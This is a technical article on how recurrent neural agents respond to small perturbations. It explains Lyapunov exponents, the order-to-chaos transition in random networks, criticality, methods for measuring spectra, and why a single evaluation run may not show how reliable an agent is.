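# Sensitivity of recurrent neural agents to small perturbations, and what a single evaluation run shows

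## Recurrent agents, small changes and repeatable tests

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. A recurrent agent uses such a network to choose the actions of a robot, a game character or a piece of software, based on the current observation and an internal state left over from earlier steps. Because each state feeds into the next, a tiny change at one step can affect every step after it. The change may fade, persist, or grow until the agent does something quite different. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (anything that evolves over time under a fixed rule) have tools for telling these cases apart. The main one is the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which two nearly identical runs move apart or together. People who test agents face the same issue when they have a score from one run and want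 to know what the agent will do on the next.

### The update rule

Two functions are enough to describe a recurrent agent:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_\theta(h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ is the set of weights, which are learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The hidden state $h_t$ is a vector that holds everything the agent remembers from earlier in the task. The first function, $f$, combines the old hidden state with the new observation to produce the new hidden state. The second, the policy, turns that hidden state into an action. (Many researchers use "policy" for both functions together.) In the simplest recurrent network, $f$ multiplies the observation by one weight matrix and the old hidden state by another, adds the two results and a constant vector, and maps each number in the sum into the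 range from −1 to 1.

Memory helps an agent when different situations can look the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what lies in front of it. A view of a door could match many places, each of which may call for a different move, but a policy without memory has to treat all those doors alike. A recurrent policy can use what came before, and *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes it as approximating a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world given the observations so far. An agent could store its whole history instead, but the history gets longer at every step, while the hidden state keeps a fixed size.

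Plain recurrent networks are slow to learn dependencies that span many time steps, because the error signal decays as training sends it back through those steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM to address this in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). Its gates, which are learned multipliers, control access to a protected memory. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) described a simpler gated unit, now called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Its reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into a proposed new one, and its update gate sets how much of the old state carries over.

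A very small GRU already shows how differently a network can treat two small changes. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, construct one with only two numbers in its hidden state and with every gate fixed at one half:

$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}v_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(o_t), \qquad w_t = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2w_{t-1})$$

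The squeezing function, tanh, leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large ones close to −1 or 1. Suppose two copies of this network receive identical observations, but their values of $v$ start 0.001 apart. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels the observations, so the gap halves at each step and is about a millionth after ten steps.

If the copies differ in $w$ instead, with one at exactly 0 and the other at one millionth, the first stays at 0 forever. In the second, $\tanh(2w)$ is close to $2w$ while $w$ is small, so $w$ grows by half at each step. It passes 0.9 after about forty steps and levels off near 0.96. The difference between the copies has then grown from one millionth to nearly one, even though $w$ must stay between −1 and 1. Whether a small change grows also depends on the current state, since a change to a $w$ that has already settled near 0.96 shrinks.

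None of this has to affect behaviour. If the policy reads only $v$, the two copies end up acting alike however far apart their values of $w$ are. Measuring a difference in the hidden state therefore doesn't necessarily measure a difference in behaviour, or vice versa.

### What the closed loop adds

An agent and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation. When an agent moves a robot, for example, the robot's camera points somewhere else, and the new image updates the hidden state, which helps determine the next action. A network that transcribes a recording is not in such a loop, because it receives the same audio whatever it writes.

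With $s_t$ for the state of the environment, the other half of the loop is

$$s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1})$$

where $M$ is the rule by which the environment changes and $O$ is whatever the sensors pick up. Both may include random noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, treat the pair $(s_t, h_t)$ as one joint state that moves under one joint rule, and for questions of sensitivity this is the natural object to study. The network alone can mislead in both directions. Its memory might forget every nudge within a few steps while the agent balances a pole on a cart, where any lean that the agent fails to correct gets worse by itself. Or the memory might amplify nudges while the robot drives down a narrow corridor whose walls push it back into line.

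Many agents also choose from a small set of actions, so a small change affects their behavior abruptly. As long as "turn left" remains the top choice, a slight shift in the hidden state alters nothing outside the network. Once the shift changes the top choice to "turn right", the two runs take different actions and from then on receive different observations as well. A tester who watches only the actions may see the runs match for two hundred steps and then stop matching.

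An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending one. Its trajectory is the full sequence of states, observations and actions. The designer assigns numbers, called rewards, to good and bad events, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during the episode. Training methods often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and for 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to collect rewards sooner. Very different trajectories can have the same return.

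Designers obtain the parameters $\theta$ in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the return tends to rise. In evolution, a program scores many variants of the parameters, favours those that do well, randomly alters copies of them and repeats the cycle. Evolution needs only the scores. Li and colleagues train recurrent policies in both ways. Both methods draw many random numbers, for the initial weights, the trial actions or the mutations. The training seed is the number that fixes these draws and so determines which network training produces.

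### Where a difference can enter

A small change, or perturbation, can get into the loop at five places.

- The environment's starting state. The robot begins a millimetre further to the left.
- An observation. A sensor reads slightly high, or one pixel changes.
- The hidden state. An experimenter adds a tiny vector to $h$ directly, or a program fails to clear the memory left by the previous episode.
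- The trained parameters or the training seed. Storing the weights with fewer digits nudges each of them a little.
- The rounding of arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result.

Comparing training seeds tests the training recipe, whereas the other comparisons in this list test a finished agent. Even changing the seed from 1 to 2 may produce a network that shares no weights with the first. The spread between seeds and the spread within one trained agent therefore need to be recorded separately. In one of their memory tests, Wang and colleagues train five networks from five seeds and run each for ten evaluation episodes. Running a single network for fifty episodes would take about as much testing but would not show how much results vary between training runs.

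Rounding is the source of perturbation that people most easily overlook, because nobody introduces it deliberately. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Large models run on chips that divide long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary between runs. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) traces such differences in the servers that run language models to two causes, batching (handling several requests together) and the order in which small programs on the chip execute. A user who changes nothing may therefore still get a perturbation in the last digit.

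A sixth source of difference is noise that the designer adds on purpose and can turn down. Many policies output a probability for each action, and the program then draws one at random, so two runs from identical starting points will soon differ. Designers often want this because it lets an agent explore during training, and language models usually pick each next piece of text by such a draw. Sensitivity, by contrast, concerns what happens to a difference once it is inside the loop, wherever it came from.

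Randomness and sensitivity are hard to separate in practice, because a single random draw can be the small change that the loop amplifies. An experimenter can separate them by giving two copies of the agent the same list of random draws and perturbing only one copy. If the copies still diverge, the draws alone cannot explain it. Different answers on different days do not establish that an agent is sensitive, let alone chaotic.

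### Repeatable, reproducible, predictive

A tester might run two delivery robots in a simulator that has its own random seed, which fixes the starting position and the sensor noise. The first robot samples its actions. In twenty attempts, it takes twenty different paths across the warehouse and arrives every time, whichever corner it starts from. The second robot always takes its top-ranked action. In twenty attempts under seed 7, it follows exactly the same path and arrives every time. Under twenty other seeds, it falls over sixteen times.

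The second robot's runs are repeatable, meaning that they follow the same trajectory when restarted under the same settings, but the first robot is better at delivering parcels. As Dhage writes, "a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible". People can also mistake steady scores for a steady agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed set of software tests gives the same pass to quite different trajectories, so close agreement between repeated scores is evidence about the scorer but little evidence about whether the agent repeats itself.

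A reproducible result is a conclusion that a fresh, independent test confirms within its stated error, so reproducibility depends on how the conclusion is worded. "The second robot arrives under seed 7" is reproducible, because any laboratory with the same files can check it, but it is nearly useless. "The second robot arrives under roughly one seed in five" is worth knowing, and it may also be reproducible if the tester gives a realistic margin of error. "The second robot arrives" would fail the first fresh test. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents work on simulations of power grids, adopts this sort of standard. It fixes the cases and simulator settings so that the scoring is deterministic, runs each agent repeatedly, and compares success rates without requiring identical transcripts.

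A score is predictive if testers can use it to forecast how the agent will behave later, on jobs that were not in the test. A reproducible score may not be predictive. If every simulated floor was dry, ten laboratories could reproduce the first robot's perfect record, and the robot might still slip on its first wet floor.

Research fields do not agree on the terms for repeated tests. The international vocabulary of metrology, reprinted in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), defines repeatability as the precision of measurements made over a short period with the same procedure, operators, equipment and location. It defines reproducibility as their precision when things such as the location, operators and equipment differ. Both terms describe how much measurements scatter, so neither requires an identical trajectory. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used to label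 checked results "reproduced" and "replicated" in the opposite sense from other research communities, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping the two. Readers who find either word in an older computing paper therefore have to check which sense the author intended.

For any recurrent agent, we therefore need to find out whether its path repeats, whether its score repeats, and whether its score predicts what it does later. Sensitivity to small changes most directly affects whether the path repeats. How much it affects the score's repeatability and predictive value is an open question. The answer depends on whether trained agents damp or amplify small changes, and on how the amplified differences affect the score.

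This problem affects most published agent scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that most researchers run an agent once on each task and report the fraction of tasks it completed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats such a run as a sample, and notes that a single pass looks the same whether the agent is competent or passes only one time in five. Likewise, the tester who has seen the second robot succeed under seed 7 cannot tell from that run whether it succeeds reliably.

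If the closed loop damps small changes, that one run can represent all the runs that start close to it, and moving the robot a millimetre and trying again would teach the tester very little. If the loop amplifies them, the run is only one of many different runs that could follow from nearly the same start, and the tester has not seen the others. Even then the scores might agree, as they do for the first robot, whose many paths all end at the right door. A loop that damps small changes may also make the robot fall every time. A tester who has time for a hundred more runs has to divide them among repeats of the same start, new starting positions and freshly trained copies of the agent, and the sensible split depends on which of these cases holds.

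## What makes a system ordered, critical or chaotic

When two runs of a closed loop start a small distance apart, each step multiplies that distance by some factor. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of this factor. If the exponent is negative, the runs come together and the system is ordered. If it is positive, the runs separate exponentially, and the system is chaotic if its state stays bounded. In the critical regime between these two, the exponent is close to zero and the distance grows or shrinks slowly, if at all.

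Mathematicians developed these definitions for systems that run forever under a fixed rule. An agent may run for only a few hundred steps, choose from a handful of actions and pick some of them at random, so applying the definitions to it takes some care.

### The largest exponent

Let $x_t$ be the complete state of the system at step $t$. For a recurrent agent, that means the state of the environment together with the hidden state. Start a second copy at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the first, and let $d_t(\varepsilon)$ be the distance between them after $t$ steps. The largest exponent is

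$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{d_t(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

for almost any direction of the initial displacement. The order of the two limits matters, as Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) explain in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*. If every number in the state lies between −1 and 1, two copies can only get so far apart. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the gap in a chaotic system soon reaches that ceiling, and dividing by an ever larger $t$ then drives the result to zero. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ first leaves the gap room to keep growing for as long as the measurement lasts.

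An infinitely small gap also simplifies the calculation, because its growth depends only on the slope of the update rule. When the state is a single number, the exponent is the average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value along the trajectory. When the state has several numbers, the Jacobian (the matrix of the update rule's partial derivatives) replaces the slope, and the gap after many steps is the initial gap multiplied by each step's Jacobian in turn.

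In the two-number GRU described earlier, $v$ has a slope of one half everywhere, so its exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69 per step. The exponent of $w$ depends on where $w$ starts. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, where the slope is 1.5 and the exponent is 0.41. From any start above zero, it levels off near 0.96, where the slope is about 0.58 and the exponent is −0.54.

In many systems the exponent depends only mildly on the starting point. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. If long runs on an attractor all spend the same fraction of their time in any given part of it, a property called ergodicity, then almost every starting point in the basin has the same exponent. A system with several attractors can have a different exponent on each.

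*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) applies the definition to reinforcement learning. It treats the policy as part of the rule that produces the next state, so the exponent describes the closed loop of policy and environment. Retraining the agent can therefore change the exponent even if the environment stays the same.

### Stretching within bounds

A system whose state has $N$ numbers has $N$ Lyapunov exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. A tiny ball of starting states turns into an ellipsoid as the system runs, and each exponent is the long-run growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. Almost any perturbation has some component along the fastest-growing axis, so the largest exponent eventually determines how fast two nearby runs separate or converge. Clark (2026) notes in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* that smooth changes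 of coordinates leave the spectrum unchanged. This is useful for agents, whose combined state may include positions in metres, joint angles and hidden-state values in arbitrary units.

The sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of volume. Suppose a system with two variables stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5 per step and shrinks the other to 0.4 of its length. The exponents are 0.41 and −0.92, which sum to −0.51. At each step, a small patch of starting states gets longer but keeps only 60% of its area.

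Chaos needs folding as well as stretching. If the rule is linear, the patch only stretches, without limit. Any two runs separate, but each is simple to forecast. Folding turns the stretched states back towards the region they came from, much as a baker folds dough after rolling it out. In a recurrent network the squeezing function does this, and for a robot it might be a wall or a joint limit. Folding brings together states that were far apart, and stretching then separates states that were close. Repeating the two makes a bounded trajectory hard to predict.

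Chaos in a system with friction or some other form of decay therefore usually shows up as a positive largest Lyapunov exponent and a negative sum of the exponents. The negative sum means that volumes in state space shrink, so a bounded trajectory settles onto an attractor with zero volume. It doesn't guarantee that the trajectory stays bounded, as the needle example shows, so boundedness needs a separate check. A frictionless mechanical system can be chaotic with a sum of zero, but few trained agents resemble one.

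The spectrum also gives an estimate of the attractor's dimension. The exponents are added from the largest downwards until the next one would make the total negative. Each exponent added counts as one dimension, and the next one counts as a fraction, which is the total so far divided by the size of that exponent. For the exponents 0.41 and −0.92 this gives 1 + 0.41/0.92, or about 1.4 dimensions, which would apply if some folding kept the two variables in bounds. Engelken and colleagues found that chaotic activity in large random networks, simulated in nearly continuous time, occupied less than a tenth of the available dimensions. Stronger connections made the fastest-growing direction grow faster, but other directions contracted more, so the average exponent stayed the same.

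### The transition at g = 1

The standard example of a network that changes from order to chaos is one that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed in 1988. It has $N$ units, random connections and no input:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\tanh(h_j)$$

Each unit decays towards zero by itself and receives a weighted sum of the others' outputs. The weights $J_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$. Dividing the variance by $N$ keeps the total input to a unit at about the same size in small and large networks, so the gain $g$ alone sets how strongly the units affect one another. Time is continuous and is measured in multiples of a single unit's decay time.

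If every unit is at zero, the network stays there, because tanh(0) = 0. To see whether this silent state is stable, nudge it by a small vector $u$. Near zero tanh is almost a straight line with slope 1, so

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (-I + J)\,u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The part of $u$ that lies along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ grows at the rate $\mathrm{Re}(\mu) - 1$. A theorem about random matrices, the circular law, gives the eigenvalues: in a large network they spread evenly over a disc of radius $g$ in the complex plane. The largest real part is thus close to $g$, and the fastest growth rate is $g - 1$. At $g = 0.8$ even the slowest nudge decays at a rate of 0.2. At $g = 1.2$ some nudges grow at a rate of 0.2, and the network leaves the silent state.

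A discrete-time version without the decay term has the same threshold. Near the silent state, each step multiplies a small perturbation by at most about $g$ in the long run, so the exponent of that state is ln $g$, which changes sign at $g = 1$.

The calculation doesn't show where the network goes after it leaves zero. It could settle into another constant state or a repeating loop. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, work this out with mean-field theory, which replaces the input from all the other units with a random signal and requires that signal to have the same statistics as the activity it produces. Above $g = 1$ their equations have constant, periodic and chaotic solutions. They test the stability of these solutions by comparing two copies of the network with identical weights, and find that the constant ones are unstable. In the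 limit of a very large network only the chaotic solutions remain, which agrees with the 1988 analysis.

Just above the threshold the chaos is weak. Engelken and colleagues give the largest exponent there as about $\tfrac12(g-1)^2$, which at $g = 1.2$ is 0.02. That is a tenth of the rate at which activity first leaves zero. The reason is that tanh flattens out away from zero, so active units pass on changes less strongly than silent ones do. A formula for the discrete version, which Clark credits to earlier work by Molgedey and colleagues, makes this explicit:

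$$\lambda_{\max} = \ln(g\,s)$$

Here $s$ is the root-mean-square slope of tanh over the units' activity. It equals 1 in the silent state and falls as the activity grows. Raising the gain therefore strengthens the connections but also flattens the units' response, so the exponent rises only slowly.

Even before training, $g = 1$ does not predict the behaviour of a network of ordinary size very well. Engelken and colleagues built 100 random networks of each size and searched for the gain at which each one became chaotic. The median gain was about 1.1 for networks with 10,000 units and about 4 for those with 50 units. Many of the small networks never became chaotic at any gain tested.

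The threshold also depends on the network's design. Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks*, found that large networks have no transition and are chaotic even at small gains if the units' response rises sharply enough near its threshold. In the gated networks of Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, the silent state loses stability at a gain of 2 when the gates have no bias, because the gates are then half open and halve the signal passing through them. The gain alone is therefore not enough to tell which regime a GRU is in.

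### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to the largest error that a forecaster can accept gives the prediction horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{initial error}}$$

Suppose the exponent is 0.16 per step, so that errors grow by about 17% per step and double roughly every four steps. An initial error of 0.0001 then reaches size 1 after ln(10,000)/0.16, or about 58 steps. Making the sensor 100 times more precise adds only ln(100)/0.16, or about 29 steps, and each further hundredfold improvement adds the same number.

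The formula also applies to accidental errors such as rounding. Double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 by about one part in $10^{16}$. At the same exponent, an error of that size grows to 1 after about 230 steps. Two runs that differ only in the order in which they add numbers could therefore look identical for most of a 250-step episode and diverge near the end.

A positive exponent has little practical effect if the horizon is longer than the episode. At 0.001 per step, a difference grows by only 22% in 200 steps, and a tester would struggle to tell that system from a critical one. The formula gives only an estimate, because the growth rate varies along the trajectory and falls once the error is no longer small. It estimates when the path becomes unpredictable, but the score may become unpredictable much later or not be affected at all.

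### Three meanings of "critical"

Researchers use the word "critical" for at least three different conditions, and a network can meet one without meeting the others.

In dynamical systems, "critical" means that the largest Lyapunov exponent is near zero, which is often called the edge of chaos. The same idea applies to networks without recurrence, with layers in place of time steps. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a deep network as critical when the signal neither explodes nor dies out from layer to layer. One of its tests is whether the squared distance between two similar inputs stays the same, on average, as the inputs pass through a layer.

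In statistical physics, criticality refers to the boundary between an ordered and a disordered phase. The standard model is the Ising model, a collection of units that are each +1 or −1. Each unit tends to take the value that its neighbours favour, and a temperature sets how often it flips the other way at random. In *When to be critical?*, Khajehabdollahi, Prosi and colleagues (2023) control simulated foraging agents with small Ising networks. They vary each network's temperature until its heat capacity, a measure of how much its energy fluctuates, reaches a peak. They measure the agent's distance from criticality by the temperature change needed to reach that peak.

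This measure doesn't compare two runs. At a high temperature the units flip almost at random, so two runs of a disordered agent will look quite different even if the network doesn't amplify small differences.

The third meaning comes from the study of activity that spreads, as in an epidemic or a chain of firing neurons. The branching ratio is the average number of units that one active unit activates at the next step. If the ratio is below one, the activity dies out, and if it is above one, the activity tends to spread. At a ratio of 0.9, a cascade started by one unit averages ten activations, including the first, and at 0.99 it averages a hundred. At exactly one, cascades have no typical size and range from a single unit to most of the network.

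These conditions coincide in some simple systems. In the large random tanh network, the Lyapunov exponent crosses zero at the gain where the network passes from a silent phase to a fluctuating one, so the dynamical and physical meanings of "critical" agree. The branching ratio agrees with the exponent when the network starts silent, because one active unit is then the perturbation and the logarithm of the branching ratio is its growth rate.

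Once the network is constantly active, the ratio no longer indicates whether differences between two copies are growing or shrinking. If activity holds steady without outside input, each active unit must have one successor on average, so the ratio is one in both cases. Whether a network has a transition to chaos can also depend on the type of unit. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025) discusses networks in which a few connections are far stronger than the rest. It cites an earlier analysis, which found that such networks have both a transition to chaos and cascades of all sizes if their units are either on or off. With tanh units, an infinitely large network of the same kind is always chaotic, so it has no transition.

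An exponent near zero doesn't imply that a network is close to chaos. A network that stores a number by copying it unchanged from step to step also preserves any error in that number exactly, so the exponent in that direction is zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that gates can produce this kind of memory over a wide range of settings. A network can also go from order to chaos without its exponent passing through values near zero. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) describes random networks in which chaos appears abruptly, with an exponent already well above zero.

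An agent described as "subcritical" because of its heat capacity still needs its exponent measured, because only the exponent measures what happens to the difference between two runs. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues argue that most results about criticality carry over from one kind of gradual transition to another. That may be true of broad claims, such as the much-debated one that networks compute best near the boundary, but it isn't a safe way to infer whether an agent's runs will repeat.

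### Hard cases

A positive exponent at an unstable balance point does not show that a system is chaotic. Wang, Herbert and Gao give an example whose state is a single number. The policy multiplies the state by a constant $\theta$ greater than 1, and the environment cuts off the result at −1 and 1. At exactly zero the exponent is ln $\theta$, which is 0.16 if $\theta$ is about 1.17. But the system is not chaotic, because a run that starts at zero stays there and any other run moves to one end of the range and stops. To establish chaos, a researcher has to find a positive exponent on the attractor, where the runs spend their time.

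The same example has two attractors, at −1 and 1, and both are as stable as possible. A run that starts at 0.0001 ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.0001 ends at −1. If the two attractors stood for a robot's left and right exits, a push of 0.0002 from one start to the other would change which exit the robot took, even though every attractor is in the ordered regime. The exponent doesn't capture this because it describes infinitely small pushes, which never carry a settled run across the boundary between basins. Engelken and colleagues report that trained networks often have more than one attractor. Clark mentions a more extreme case from simulations of spiking neurons, called stable chaos, in which the activity recovers from infinitely small changes but not from the removal of one spike.

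The exponent also misses the abrupt switches between top-ranked actions described earlier. Its definition shrinks the perturbation to zero before taking the long-time limit, so the perturbation is too small to change the agent's choice unless two actions are exactly tied. For agents that always take their top-ranked action, a negative exponent is therefore weak evidence that the path repeats, unless someone also tests perturbations of the size the agent will encounter.

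A limit cycle is an attractor that is a repeating loop, such as a steady walking gait. If a walking robot is pushed slightly forward along its cycle, it stays ahead of an undisturbed copy by the same fraction of a second indefinitely. Because this gap is constant, the exponent along the loop is always zero in continuous time. When Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network to produce a sine wave, its largest exponent fell to zero. The network wasn't critical, since pushes in every other direction died out. The second-largest exponent distinguishes a stable loop from a critical system, because it is clearly negative on the loop.

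In discrete time, a loop that repeats exactly after a whole number of steps has no such neutral direction, and if the loop is stable, its largest exponent is negative. A simulator that approximates continuous motion with very short steps usually still gives an exponent near zero. In either case, a tester who compares the two robots step by step will find a lasting difference between their paths, even though both walk the same way.

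An agent can be chaotic for only part of an episode. Suppose differences grow exponentially at a rate of 0.16 per step for the first 50 steps, while the agent searches for its target, and shrink at 0.1 per step after finding it. The exponent is −0.1, because it is an average over infinitely many steps and the first 50 don't affect it. But after 50 steps a difference is nearly 3,000 times its original size, and it takes another 80 steps to shrink back. In a 60-step episode, the agent would look very sensitive. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found gated networks with a stable resting state that the network may reach only after a long chaotic phase. Clark cites work suggesting that models that refine an answer in repeated passes behave this way on harder problems, staying for a while near solutions that are almost correct. An agent that acts during the chaotic phase may converge too late, because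 it can't undo the moves it has already made.

When two copies of an agent that acts at random start in the same state and differ only in their random draws, the definition can't be applied, because it divides by the initial distance, which is zero. Giving both copies the shared list of draws described earlier solves this, since they can then start a small distance apart. Engelken and colleagues did the equivalent by giving networks a fixed recording of random noise. Stronger noise lowered the largest exponent, and sufficiently strong noise removed the chaos, so that copies with different starting states converged on the same trajectory. An agent can therefore behave differently every time it runs and still be in the ordered regime.

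Their noise was a smooth addition to each unit's input, whereas a policy usually uses its random draw to choose one of a few actions. Suppose a perturbation permanently raises the probability of turning left from 0.600 to 0.601. If the perturbed and unperturbed copies share the same random draws, they will choose differently about once in a thousand steps, so a 200-step episode has an 18% chance of including at least one different action. After the first different action, the gap between the copies depends on how the loop responds to a change of action.

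## How sensitivity to a small change is measured

The largest Lyapunov exponent is defined for an infinitely small gap between two runs and an infinitely long time. A computer cannot run two copies of a system that close together or run them forever, so researchers either start two copies a small distance apart or use derivatives to follow an infinitely small gap for a limited number of steps. Skokos (2008), in *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation*, traces these methods to the late 1970s, about a decade after Oseledec proved the theorem on which they rest.

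### Running two copies

The paired-run method compares a reference run with a slightly displaced copy.

1. Run the system until it has settled, and discard those steps.
2. Copy its complete state and displace the copy by a small distance $d_0$.
3. Run both for $\tau$ steps with the same outside inputs and the same random numbers.
4. Record the distance $d_i$ between them.
5. Move the copy back along the line that joins the two states, until the distance is $d_0$ again.
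6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over $n$ intervals and average the logarithms of the growth factors:

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{n\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_0}$$

Suppose the displacement is 0.0001 and each interval lasts ten steps.

| Interval | Gap at the start | Gap after ten steps | Growth factor | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 4 | 1.39 |
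| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 6 | 1.79 |

The logarithms add up to 4.79, and dividing by 30 steps gives an exponent of about 0.16 per step. Averaging the growth factors instead would be a mistake. If a gap grows tenfold in one interval and shrinks to a tenth of that size in the next, it returns to its original size. The logarithms average to zero, which correctly reflects no net growth, but the factors average about 5.

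Shrinking the gap back keeps it in the range where its growth depends only on the slope of the update rule. Without that step, the estimate works only for times that are "long (but not too long)", as Mathiesen and Cvitanović write in *Lyapunov exponents*. In an ordered system, the gap shrinks on its own, so step 5 must enlarge it instead. Otherwise, at an exponent of −0.69, a gap of 0.0001 would fall to the level of double-precision rounding after about 40 steps. The copies could then become identical, leaving a gap of zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

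Matzner (2017), in *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos*, describes a complete procedure for recurrent networks without an environment. The network receives 2,000 random inputs, and Matzner discards the first 1,000 steps. He then copies the network and adds $10^{-12}$ to the activity of one unit in the copy. After every step, he measures the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the two networks' activities, then scales it back to $10^{-12}$. He repeats this for every unit and averages the results.

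When two copies of an agent run in a closed loop, each must act in its own instance of the environment and receive its own observations. Only inputs from outside the loop, such as the simulator's random draws, should be the same for both. Replaying one copy's observations to the other breaks the loop, so the experiment then measures the network alone.

Li and colleagues replayed a repeating sequence of observations to trained networks, starting from 100,000 random hidden states, to find the loops that the hidden states settled into. Most of the stable loops produced actions that would not have led to those observations, so an agent whose actions determined what it observed could not have stayed in them.

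Step 5 can also be difficult with an agent. A hidden state can usually be set to any value in its range, but the simulator must also accept an arbitrary state of the environment. Even then, if two robots have passed a pillar on opposite sides, the point between them may lie inside the pillar. The experimenter can instead start many pairs of short runs at different points along one run, and stop each pair before its gap gets large.

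Short pairs tend to underestimate the exponent, because each new displacement points in a random direction and has little time to turn towards the fastest-growing one. In a state with 1,000 numbers, a random displacement typically has about 3% of its length in any given direction. If the rest of the displacement dies out, the estimate from a 20-step pair is too low by about 0.17 per step, so a true exponent of 0.16 would look like zero.

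### The full spectrum

A single displaced copy gives only the largest exponent. Adding more copies doesn't by itself give the others, because all the gaps turn towards the same direction. Benettin and colleagues solved this by repeatedly making the gaps perpendicular to each other again, and Skokos calls their procedure the standard method.

The experimenter displaces several copies in perpendicular directions and runs them for an interval. The first gap keeps its new direction, and the experimenter subtracts from each later gap the parts that lie along the gaps before it (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation). The experimenter then records the remaining lengths and resets all the gaps to their original size. The logarithm of each length's growth, averaged over repeated intervals, gives one exponent.

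The earlier example of a system that stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5 per step and shrinks the other to 0.4 of its length shows why this works. Two gaps that start in different directions soon point almost the same way, and both grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. But the area of the parallelogram between them is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, at each step. Since its base is multiplied by 1.5, its height is multiplied by 0.4, and the height is what remains of the second gap after the subtraction. The two exponents are the logarithms of 1.5 and 0.4, which are 0.41 and −0.92.

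This method needs one extra run for each exponent. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) applies it to simulated robots with at most 18 state variables, so 18 extra runs are enough to cover every direction. An agent with 500 hidden units would need more than 500 extra runs to measure every exponent, but only one to measure the largest.

The QR method replaces the displaced copies with derivatives. At each step $s$, the experimenter calculates the Jacobian $D_s$ of the update rule and applies it to a set of perpendicular vectors of length one, which form the columns of a matrix $Q_s$. A standard factorisation then splits the result in two:

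$$D_s Q_s = Q_{s+1}R_{s+1}$$

The columns of $Q_{s+1}$ are again perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal of $R_{s+1}$ holds the factors by which the vectors stretched or shrank. Averaging the logarithms of these factors over time gives the exponents. The arithmetic corresponds to Gram–Schmidt, but the gaps are infinitely small throughout, so they cannot saturate and the experimenter does not have to choose a displacement.

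The factorisation can be done every several steps instead of at every step, but the interval can't be too long. With exponents of 0.41 and −0.92, the gap between the logarithms of the two stretching factors grows by 1.33 per step, so after 14 steps one factor is about a hundred million times the other. Soon afterwards, the smaller one is lost to rounding error. Engelken and colleagues suggest making a rough estimate of the spectrum first and using it to choose the interval. When they left too many steps between factorisations, the errors appeared first in the most negative exponents.

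The matrix work for a full spectrum grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling the size of the state takes about eight times as much work. Even so, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, computed spectra for LSTMs in about 4% of the time it took to train them. Having an exact formula for the Jacobian reduced the computing time. Factorising takes the most time, and they estimate that doing it only every ten steps would make the calculation about ten times faster.

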